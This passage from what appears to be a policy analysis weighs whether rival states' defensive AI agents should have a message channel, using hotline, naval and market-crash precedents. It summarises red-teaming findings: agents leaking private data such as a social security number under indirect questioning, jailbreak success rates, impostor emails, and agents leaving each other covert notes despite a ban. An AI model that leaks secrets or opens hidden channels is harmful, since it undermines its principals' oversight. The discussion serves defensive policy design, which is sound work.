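For companies the objection is different, because their software can bind them fairly easily. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly all American states have adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has seen the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. A firm that let its agent negotiate freely with a rival's agent might have to honour,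 or pay for, terms that its managers would never have accepted.

Telling the other side what an agent's limits are answers much of this. The Vienna Convention points the same way, since a state that restricts what its representative may agree to can't use the restriction to escape a treaty unless it told the other side beforehand. A and B could exchange their agents' authority limits in peacetime, in a document signed by people with the power to do so. Armies already delegate in a similar way. The Hague Regulations of 1907 recognise local armistices, which cover only certain forces in a fixed area, and commanders have long arranged short truces in their own sectors to collect the wounded.

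An agent could also make promises only about its own behaviour, such as the ten-minute lock on A's scanner. B then doesn't need to know whether A is legally bound, and the promise expires before a minister is likely to object.

### The false comfort of a safety device

A channel might make each encounter between the agents safer but increase the number of encounters. For example, a ministry may have kept a person in charge of cutting network links because a mistaken cut could start a clash. Once the agents can explain their mistakes to each other, an official may argue that the person is an unnecessary delay, or that the backup systems cost too much. If a channel halved the chance that an encounter led to a harmful clash, but the two states had three times as many encounters, total harm would rise by half. A channel that cut the chance by nine-tenths would leave both sides better off as long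 as encounters increased less than tenfold.

The evidence on whether people take more risks when they are better protected comes mostly from roads, and it is mixed. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) concluded that American safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks. *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them. But *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless. Drivers also differ from ministries, since a driver who takes a risk may die of it. This research makes the worry reasonable but gives no usable estimate of how large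 the effect would be for armed rivals.

Overconfidence can also arise during an incident. In one of Shapira and colleagues' trials, a researcher posed as the owner of two agents and emailed them, claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat and email accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the email. But they checked the claim by sending a message to the supposedly stolen chat account to ask whether it was genuine, and each then treated the other's agreement as further support. The agents would have been just as sure if the accounts really had been stolen. If A's and B's agents agreed on the cause of a clash, duty officers might likewise trust the explanation too much.

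Supporters of a channel can answer that states are automating their defences anyway. If they are doing so because of attacks at machine speed, as Rickli and Knappe argue, withholding a channel will not bring the slower systems back. The objection would also count against hotlines and circuit breakers, which make automation look safer too. It is stronger if states are holding back mainly because they fear accidents, since a channel could then remove a useful restraint. A channel probably changes little if states fear falling behind. The two governments could also make the channel conditional on keeping the backups and the human checks, although each would find it hard to verify that the other had kept them.

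### What the messages give away

Even a short, honest message can reveal a secret. If A's agent tells B's that it is searching for an intruder, it also reveals that A has detected one. If B's intelligence service planted the intruder's software, the message gives that service time to remove the evidence. A defender may have good reasons to let a rival remain mistaken, as Japan's commanders did in 1904.

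Free conversation reveals far more. In the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, attempts to extract private information succeeded in 37 to 88 per cent of cases, and the more capable models leaked more. Leaks were hard to avoid because the assistants had to share some information to do their job. An estate agent needs to know that a client wants a guest room, but not which relatives visit, how often or from where. A's agent would face the same choice about what to share in every message, for example when it had to describe the intruder's software without revealing how A had detected it.

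An agent that refuses a direct question can still leak the answer. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* refused to give a researcher a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole message. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of automated questioners, shows that a questioner can sometimes infer sensitive facts from replies that never state them. Using a larger model as the questioner nearly doubled the chance of a leak at any given turn. That chance peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges, so ending every conversation after three or four would probably help, though the richer state might still have the stronger questioner.

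A particular concern is that a channel could help one party find the other's thresholds. Suppose B's agent cuts the links once a scan exceeds some number of probes per second between 1 and 1,000. A can find the number in about ten tests by halving the range each time. Without a channel, A loses a link and risks a clash every time a test exceeds the limit. If B's agent warns A's agent before it cuts, A can run the tests with almost no loss or risk and learn to operate just below the limit.

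A fixed list also limits the damage here. One choice among eight messages carries at most three bits of information, apart from what its timing reveals, and the two governments can examine in advance what each message would reveal. B could send its warnings rarely, or vary its threshold so that a test on Monday would reveal little about Tuesday's threshold. Secrecy also has a drawback, because a limit can't deter A if A doesn't know about it. B may prefer to publish a cautious limit and keep the real one secret. These measures don't help A with the message about the intruder, and a state that suspects its rival of the intrusion would sometimes be wise to send nothing.

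### When a total ban would be better

The alternative to a ban that is easiest to defend is a channel limited to about eight signed messages, which a conventional program reads and which promise nothing beyond the agent's own next few minutes. Suppose that this channel would prevent one $100 million clash every ten years, making it worth $10 million a year. If an attacker who got in through the link could do $2 billion of damage, a ban is better once the yearly chance of that damage exceeds 0.5 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues found the same success rate for a single attempt against the most resistant model they tested. If a success meant damage on this scale, one serious attempt a year could cancel the benefit of a free-text channel. The fixed list of messages could plausibly still be better than a ban, though nobody has measured its risk.

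A ban could also be the better policy if the list of messages kept growing. Officials who found that eight messages couldn't describe their first real incident would want to add a ninth, and then a free-text field, and they could cite the flexibility that Schroeder de Witt describes as a credible reason. The same is true if the messages did too little good, because the receiving agent ignored them or the senders preferred to keep information secret, or if the channel encouraged so much extra automation that it caused more clashes than it prevented.

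A ban on channels between the agents would also have to work in practice. Agents that share a network can leave notes in each other's files, and the Claude copies that fought over a single program ended up leaving one another messages. If rival agents did the same, their principals would have a free-text channel despite the ban, without signatures, agreed meanings or a record that anyone had planned to read.

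## The case for pausing the machines and leaving negotiation to people

A and B chose their agents' speed when they let them cut links and disable machines without asking anyone, and they could choose differently. Supporters and opponents of a channel mostly treat that speed as fixed. If incidents do harm because the agents act before anyone understands what is happening, the two states could set up a circuit breaker to stop both agents early in a clash, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Officers on both sides would then settle the matter over a hotline.

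In the running example, a halt ten seconds after the first probe would have left A with an interrupted scan and B with some disabled machines. The hospital would have kept its connection, because B's agent did not strike A's servers until 25 seconds in. The plan also avoids many of the problems with a channel between the agents. No hostile text reaches an agent over a line that only people use, and officers who want to make a promise can first get the authority to keep it.

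### The hotline and the rules for ships

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, quoted by Ruhl, later recalled that the embassy could only pray the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl. The American and Soviet governments had proposed better links between their leaders earlier that year, but as part of much larger disarmament plans, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. After the crisis they agreed on the link by itself and signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

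The hotline between Moscow and Washington carried written messages rather than voice calls, under terms reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the messages passed through coding machines and teleprinters. If the wire failed, a radio circuit took over. Each government had to keep its end working at all times and deliver messages promptly to its own leader. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link so that the Soviet Union would not misunderstand American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The ships took hours to reach a new position, so a written message could still arrive in time.

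The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked much closer to the event. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and each side made threatening runs at the other's vessels. According to FAS, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiations took only two sessions of nine days each, because naval staffs dealt with practical matters and avoided political attention.

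The agreement set rules for crews operating near the other side. Ships had to keep out of the other navy's formations and could not simulate attacks on its vessels or shine lights at their bridges. Ships on surveillance duty had to keep a safe distance. Crews manoeuvring near each other had to use accepted international signals, and a special list gave short codes for particular situations, such as a ship doing oceanographic work or carrying out a salvage operation. There were also signals for questioning or cancelling a message.

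The crews were in much the same position as A's and B's agents. They were close to a rival, events could move faster than their capitals could follow, and a harmless manoeuvre could look like an attack. The two navies gave them rules of conduct and a fixed list of messages, but no power to bargain. So the best precedent for leaving negotiation to people also included a limited direct channel between the parties on the spot, although people operated it and could use their judgement when a signal seemed odd.

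The agreement also provided a way to deal with violations. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and the two navies met every year to review them. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how this arrangement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States counted eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

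John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the annual meetings, and that the Americans had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. In 1985 he called the frequency of incidents "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two governments were poor in those years, so warmer relations can't easily explain the improvement. But Lehman was judging an arrangement that the US Navy had negotiated, and some historians are less impressed. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* uses American records of the negotiations to argue that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its other military aims, and that the agreement did not ease the tension between them. Both accounts could be right, since incidents at sea can become less frequent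 while the governments remain hostile.

### Extending the rules to AI

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest examining the idea of an "international autonomous incidents agreement" but stop short of recommending one. It would set rules for how drones and other autonomous systems behave near a rival's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States would also share information about where they planned to deploy these systems in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline.

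Rules of conduct have the advantage that other states can check whether they are followed. A rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even if it can't inspect the drone's code. States could also announce rules without negotiating. If every state declared that its autonomous vehicles would fire only when fired upon, and built them accordingly, none of those vehicles would start a fight.

Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that are foolish to break. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Rules fail when following them is dangerous. For example, the law before the First World War required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

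Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that autonomous vehicles could use paint, lights or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous they are. A rival's machines could read a broadcast, so this part of the proposal already includes a one-way message between the two sides' systems. But nothing forces these markings to be accurate, and "level of autonomy" is a vague idea even to the people who operate a system. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal, or more so.

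Later writers have mostly developed the same idea. CNAS (2024) applies it to uncrewed systems and possible clashes between the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents the agreement as a forum for sharing information about deployments, which could build on the two countries' existing maritime talks. Russia Matters argues that states should act now, while AI is mature enough for the battlefield but the design of future weapons is not yet settled.

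It is less clear that the naval model can be extended to computer networks. Everyone nearby can see a warship's flag and what it does, but a scan may arrive through a machine in a third country, which can hide who sent it. Horowitz and Scharre also doubt that the United States, China and Russia share clear interests in how states should behave in cyberspace, and such agreements tend to fail without shared interests. In the running example, the most helpful rule would probably be a narrow one, such as a ban on scanning the other side's grid without notice. But an agent hunting an intruder could give a few seconds' notice at best, whereas the notice period for dangerous activities under the naval agreement is generally three to five days.

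Ruhl's proposed hotline would be used after an incident begins. It could be a new line or a promise to discuss AI incidents on existing lines between Washington and Beijing, which include a government link from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. Ruhl also draws on a 1971 US-Soviet agreement under which each side would tell the other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. Under an AI version, each side could report accidents with AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs and new military deployments.

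The line could also help when neither government owns the system causing trouble. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an AI model trained in a third country is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments would have to work out a joint response, and people are better suited to that than two agents defending separate networks.

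### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held what it called their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

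Xi's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, but the written statements that followed did more than announce further talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue that would next meet in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

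The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one refers to AI, but the two governments appear to mean the same thing. They have not published a common definition of an incident, which an incident line will need.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover human oversight and the assessment of advanced models before release. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what either side would do after an alert.

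Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues for judging these plans as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They are not arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and neither side could verify or enforce them. Lonergan thinks that the Cold War record offers some guidance but that today's rivalry and the technology both raise new difficulties.

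The two governments share some worries. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. But Lonergan adds that China also sees AI as a possible danger to Communist Party rule. A chatbot that spread political dissent might therefore count as a serious incident in Beijing but not in Washington, which would make the missing definition harder to write.

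As Bessent describes it, the channel would let each government warn the other about trouble with its own models. That would help if a government knew its model was at fault. In the running example, A's officers know after three minutes that there is a clash, but they don't know who started it, so they have no known fault to report.

### Calls that nobody answers

A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing in China, and for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in response China cancelled talks between the two countries' regional commanders and a round of their maritime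 safety meetings. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, but China refused, later saying that the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a call.

Ruhl places the balloon incident in a history of China ignoring crisis lines, but concludes that the two countries should work harder to build the habit of using them. The lines have sometimes worked. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack before the US election, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the military link to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl acknowledges that the record is hard to judge, because most crisis communications are secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline.

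The refusals were probably deliberate. A government can show anger by declining to talk, and some American officials wanted to postpone the 1980 naval meeting for a similar reason. Chinese officials have also long objected that safety rules make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, where they do not want them. This may help explain why the naval model has worked less well between these two countries. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, their 1998 maritime agreement adopted many provisions of the US-Soviet one, but Horowitz and Scharre report that incidents continued despite that agreement and another in 2014.

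If calls may go unanswered for hours or days, the machines should not restart automatically just because nobody has talked. Otherwise A and B would be relying on a conversation that one of them might refuse to have. But because the pause could last for days, both sides must be able to tolerate it.

### When only one side stops

The pause also has to cover both sides. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a treaty that would build circuit breakers into all military AI systems. Engineers would first define a measure of escalation, perhaps based on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the measure rose too fast, every system would pause or scale back its offensive actions, but sensors would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening. The essay acknowledges that a stock exchange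 can stop everyone's trading at once, while nobody has that power on a battlefield, so each side would have to stop its own machines.

Even two honest states can then end up with only one agent paused. Suppose A and B agree that an agent must stop after two hostile acts by the other side. B's agent counts A's scan at 0 seconds and A's disabling of B's machines at 10 seconds, so it stops. A's agent has counted only one hostile act, the cut links at 4 seconds. B's counterstrike would have been the second, but B's agent stopped before carrying it out. A's agent therefore keeps going against a rival that is no longer responding.

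An agent might not pause because it could be the only one to stop. With the payoffs used earlier, A's agent should hold only if it puts the chance of a strike below about 14 per cent. If pausing means holding, it must be about 86 per cent sure that B's agent has paused too. A treaty that both sides generally obey might not provide that much confidence in the middle of a clash, although good backup systems would reduce the confidence needed.

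An aggressor could also plan around the breaker. The essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that an attacker might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. It suggests measures sensitive enough to detect subtler aggression, and rules that let defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that a defender may suffer some short-term defeats, which it considers better than a wider war. That trade may be sensible for a border skirmish, but it is less attractive if an attacker can take control of a grid in the first ten seconds and the pause then protects its position.

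In the running example, a pause agreed between A and B would not bind the intruder on the ministry server. If attackers can hand over access in 22 seconds, a total halt of 25 minutes would give them plenty of time. A's agent would have to keep defending A's own machines during a pause and stop only its actions against B's. Even then, one side could mistake the other's defensive actions for an attack. B's agent cut links inside its own network, as a defender should be free to do, and A's agent treated the loss of its view as an attack.

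Some machines can't stop on request. Horowitz and Scharre point out that states use autonomous vehicles partly because they can keep working without a radio link to their commanders, so leaders who agree on a ceasefire may be unable to recall them. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they did not yet know that negotiators had signed a peace treaty. A state could program its vehicles to stop whenever they lose contact, but then the enemy could stop them by jamming their radios. For software, it would probably be safer to ban any action against the rival's machines that the agent couldn't halt within about a second.

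### How each side would know

Each agent needs a way to know that the other has paused. Silence is poor evidence, because if B's agent stops responding, A's agent may conclude that it has crashed, lost its links or is preparing something. The officers could confirm the pause by telephone, but in the running example they first speak after 25 minutes, and an agent that has paused alone is exposed until then.

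If B's breaker tripped at 10 seconds, B's agent would send A's agent a signed "paused" message, which could arrive in less than a second, and the agreed rules would require A's agent to pause as well. This would fix the problem with counting hostile acts, because one side's breaker would stop both sides even if their counts differed.

The two agents would still have to decide who stops first. If each waits for proof that the other has paused, neither will. B's agent could stop for five seconds when it sends the message and stay stopped only if A's agent confirms within that time. B would then risk being exposed for five seconds instead of 25 minutes. A lot can happen to a network in five seconds, but a state with backup systems could probably accept the risk.

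The message would also need to contain an end time. If A thinks the pause lasts half an hour and B thinks it lasts until the officers have finished talking, A's agent will appear to break it by resuming work on schedule. A workable list might therefore have four entries:

- "I am pausing until this time."
- "I confirm and am pausing too."
- "I cannot pause."
- "I am resuming."

The messages would need a separate route, since B's agent may already have cut the ordinary links. The designers of the 1963 hotline provided a radio circuit for much the same reason.

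The plan to keep the agents from negotiating now includes a direct channel between them, which differs from a channel for status messages mainly in what the agents may send. A's agent could announce a pause, but when it started the scan, it could not explain that it was looking for an intruder. If B's agent had believed that explanation, the pause might have been unnecessary. Supporters of a pause can reply that B's agent doesn't need to believe anything about A's motives, because it can see whether A's scans have stopped.

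The short list is also risky, because its purpose is to make an agent stop. An attacker with A's stolen key could send "I am pausing" to B's agent, wait for it to pause too, and then strike. B would therefore have to let its agent guard B's own machines during any pause and end the pause as soon as it saw a new attack. B's officers would also need a way, such as a telephone, to tell A's officers that the message had been false.

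## Whether silence between machines causes the spirals: evidence from markets

If rival agents spiral because they cannot talk, giving them a channel should stop the spirals. SIPRI hints at this explanation when it warns that technical faults could keep AI agents from communicating and coordinating, and cites the American stock-market crash of May 2010 as a precedent. Markets are a good test of this because programs have traded against one another for decades and exchanges keep detailed records. In the best-known cases, however, the programs could already see much of what the others were doing.

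### A $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work from 1992 that was out of print. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. A day later both sellers were asking nearly $2.8 million.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes finding the cause by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, making its copy slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy it elsewhere if anyone ordered it, so it needed a margin. Each rule made sense as long as the other seller's price was reasonable.

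Together, the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every full round. A book that started at $100 would cost $127 after one round, $1,078 after ten and $23.4 million after 52. Eisen's figures fit this closely. On the second day bordeebook asked $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at the same rate give almost exactly the peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's price reached on 18 April. Somebody had noticed by the next day, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

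This incident was slow. At one round a day, the climb from $100 would have taken more than seven weeks, and either owner could have stopped it on any day. If the rounds had been one second apart, the climb would have taken less than a minute, and even an attentive owner would probably have been too late to stop it.

It is hard to think of a message between the programs that would have helped. They could already see each other's prices. They could have announced their pricing rules, but Eisen worked out both rules from the public listing, and a program able to use the announcement could have done the same. Neither program had an instruction for dealing with an absurd price, so an alert to either owner would have been more useful than a message to the rival. A channel would also have put customers at risk, because programs able to agree to end a price spiral could also agree to keep prices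 high.

Either seller could have stopped the spiral alone, without messaging the other, by capping its price. If bordeebook had set its cap at $200, it would have reached that limit in the third round, and profnath would have settled at $199.66.

The same arithmetic applies to a clash between A's and B's agents. Suppose A's agent answers each hostile act with one that is *a* times as harmful, and B's agent does the same with a factor of *b*. The exchange grows if *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. If *a* is 1.27, B's agent can make the exchange fade only by answering with less than 79 per cent of the harm it suffers.

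Harm can escalate even when neither agent follows an aggressive rule. If both agents mean to reply in kind but each overestimates the other's last act by a fifth, the harm rises by 44 per cent in every full round. A status message that corrected the overestimates would stop this growth, but it wouldn't stop escalation between agents ordered to hit back harder than they were hit.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

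For a few minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, hundreds of billions of dollars of American share value disappeared and then came back, with no news to explain it. The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The main official account is in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which the futures regulator wrote with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Prices had already been falling that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. In Eastern time, the main events were:

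- **2:32 p.m.** A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owns. The program aims to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:32 to 2:45** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, are among the first buyers. The fund's program sells about 35,000 contracts.
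- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27** High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves. They trade more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but add only about 200 to their combined holdings.
- **2:45:28** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33** Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise.
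- **3:08** The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall.

The fund's program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But the fast traders created volume by reselling the same contracts to one another. If each contract the program sold changed hands more than about eleven times within a minute, that volume alone would make the program sell faster in the next minute, since 9 per cent of eleven is about one. The booksellers' rules reinforced each other similarly, but in the market some of the extra volume came from traders who had nothing to do with the fund.

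The traders had a way to communicate through the exchange. It showed everyone the prices and sizes of waiting orders up to ten steps above and below the last trade, and it published each completed trade, though not the traders' names. An order is a kind of message, and it binds the sender if another trader accepts it before the sender cancels.

The exchange's pause left this channel open. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, says that the CME's system stops trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range (six index points for the E-mini). During the five-second pause, traders could send, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then set a new starting price by auction. The machines could therefore adjust their offers without doing further damage, which is close to the combination of a pause and short messages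 that A and B might use.

The pause covered only the futures. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for $39.98 at 2:46 and for one cent at 2:49, after the E-mini had begun to recover. By 2:50 they were back at $39.51. Traders made over 20,000 trades across more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards.

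### Panic, lies or bad data

If machines triggered one another's selling, the fast traders are the most likely to have been involved, so Kirilenko and colleagues compared the behaviour of the 16 most active fast-trading accounts during the fall with their behaviour over the previous three days. The relationship between these accounts' holdings and price changes did not change significantly, though it did for ordinary market makers, who also buy and resell but trade much less often.

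The fast traders and market makers were also too small to absorb the sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The fast traders did some harm by selling about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, as the price fell further. But they seem to have been following their usual methods, which made things worse in those conditions, so a message telling them to stay calm would have corrected little.

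A message to other buyers might have done more. The fund could have announced beforehand that it was going to sell 75,000 contracts as protection and that it had no bad news about the companies. This practice, which traders call sunshine trading, could have drawn in buyers with enough money to absorb the sale, because a buyer's main fear is that the seller knows something bad that the buyer doesn't. But it would also have let rivals sell first and buy back at a lower price, and a seller who did have bad news could have made the same announcement.

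The market did contain false messages that day. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how Sarao, a trader in London, placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. His program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash but traded only 81 contracts. At times the orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of everything on offer. Sarao admitted adding to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers.

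It's unclear how much the fake orders mattered, since Sarao's program cancelled them at 2:40, five minutes before prices hit bottom. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that large order imbalances as far from the current price as these had almost no relationship with later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' explanation, a clumsy large sale in an already nervous market, consistent with the data. But they can't rule out that some programs reacted to the fake orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows how those programs worked.

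Aldrich and colleagues also found the best evidence that poor communication played a part. At about the time the crash began, the public system for reporting share trades started to fall behind for SPY, a fund that follows the same index as the E-mini. Traders who relied on it saw old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label late reports as delayed, and the recovery followed at once. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned when the labels showed which prices were old. If so, a simple status message helped to end the crash.

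But the labels appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. They also acknowledge that the delays may have resulted from heavy trading, and they describe these findings as preliminary.

Another explanation concerns the traders who link markets by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen, describing research with Albert Menkveld, reports that prices in different markets stopped matching just before the crash. At the worst point, sellers of the E-mini were asking over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY. The large seller was cut off from many possible buyers, which Yueshen estimates cost it between $98.6 million and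 $229.8 million. This supports a form of the silence argument, because prices in each market failed to respond to what was happening in the others. But the missing connection was trade between markets, and a communication channel would have helped only if somebody had been willing to act on the information it carried. Yueshen says that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

### Forced sales in October 2025

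A more recent cascade occurred in a market where everyone knows the rules. Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let them make large bets with a small deposit. In the sort of case *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes, a trader deposits $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10 per cent fall wipes out the deposit, so the exchange automatically closes the bet before the loss grows. Closing it means selling, which can lower the price and force the exchange to close another trader's bet.

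On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell by more than 14 per cent, from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets in about a day, and CoinGecko counted $3.21 billion in one minute. On the exchange Hyperliquid, forced sales reached $2.1 billion in 12 minutes and left losses of $304.5 million that the traders' deposits did not cover, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). Hyperliquid then closed other traders' winning bets to make up the shortfall.

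Hyperliquid publishes the rules for these closures and keeps much of its activity on a public record. Traders could therefore know what its program would do, and roughly when, in more detail than B would reveal about its agent. This knowledge did not prevent the cascade and may have made it worse, since a trader who sees forced sales coming has a reason to sell first.

The exchange's program also had little room to negotiate, because it followed a fixed rule that a request for more time would not have changed. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that such exchanges often can't leave the decision to people and recover the money later, so a fixed rule has to cover the losses immediately.

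Some cascades of this kind die out without intervention. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the process as "subcritical branching", meaning that each forced sale leads, on average, to less than one more. If the average were 0.8, a first wave of $1 billion would grow to $5 billion in total sales and then die out. The booksellers' rules had no such limit. A clash between agents would also end eventually if each action led, on average, to less than one more, but a hospital could lose its connection first.

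### Whether circuit breakers calm trading

The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, but it is one case with several possible explanations. Soon after the crash, American exchanges proposed a wider rule, which the SEC described to Congress. It would pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes. The pause was meant to give buyers time to return.

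A threshold can also speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. Traders who expect a halt may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later, which economists call the magnet effect. This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. It reached the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading.

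American exchanges fared better in March 2020, when their market-wide breaker halted trading for 15 minutes on four days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. The first American threshold was 7 per cent and the next was 13, whereas Chinese traders who resumed after the first halt were only two percentage points from losing access for the day. The design of a breaker therefore probably matters more than whether a market has one.

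A halt may also only postpone a price movement. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) proposes that buying or selling blocked by a daily price limit remains as hidden demand or supply and affects later trading. It compares this theory with about a million daily records from markets whose limits range from 2 to 20 per cent. In a clash between states, the equivalent would be an agent that keeps a list of targets during a pause and attacks them all when the pause ends.

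The closest evidence for AI agents comes from a simulated market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested traders built on language models against false news and sudden price falls. One safeguard, which made the agents check a headline against other sources, removed their effect on the market after a fake headline. It did nothing about the sudden price falls, because there the agents were reacting to prices rather than to news.

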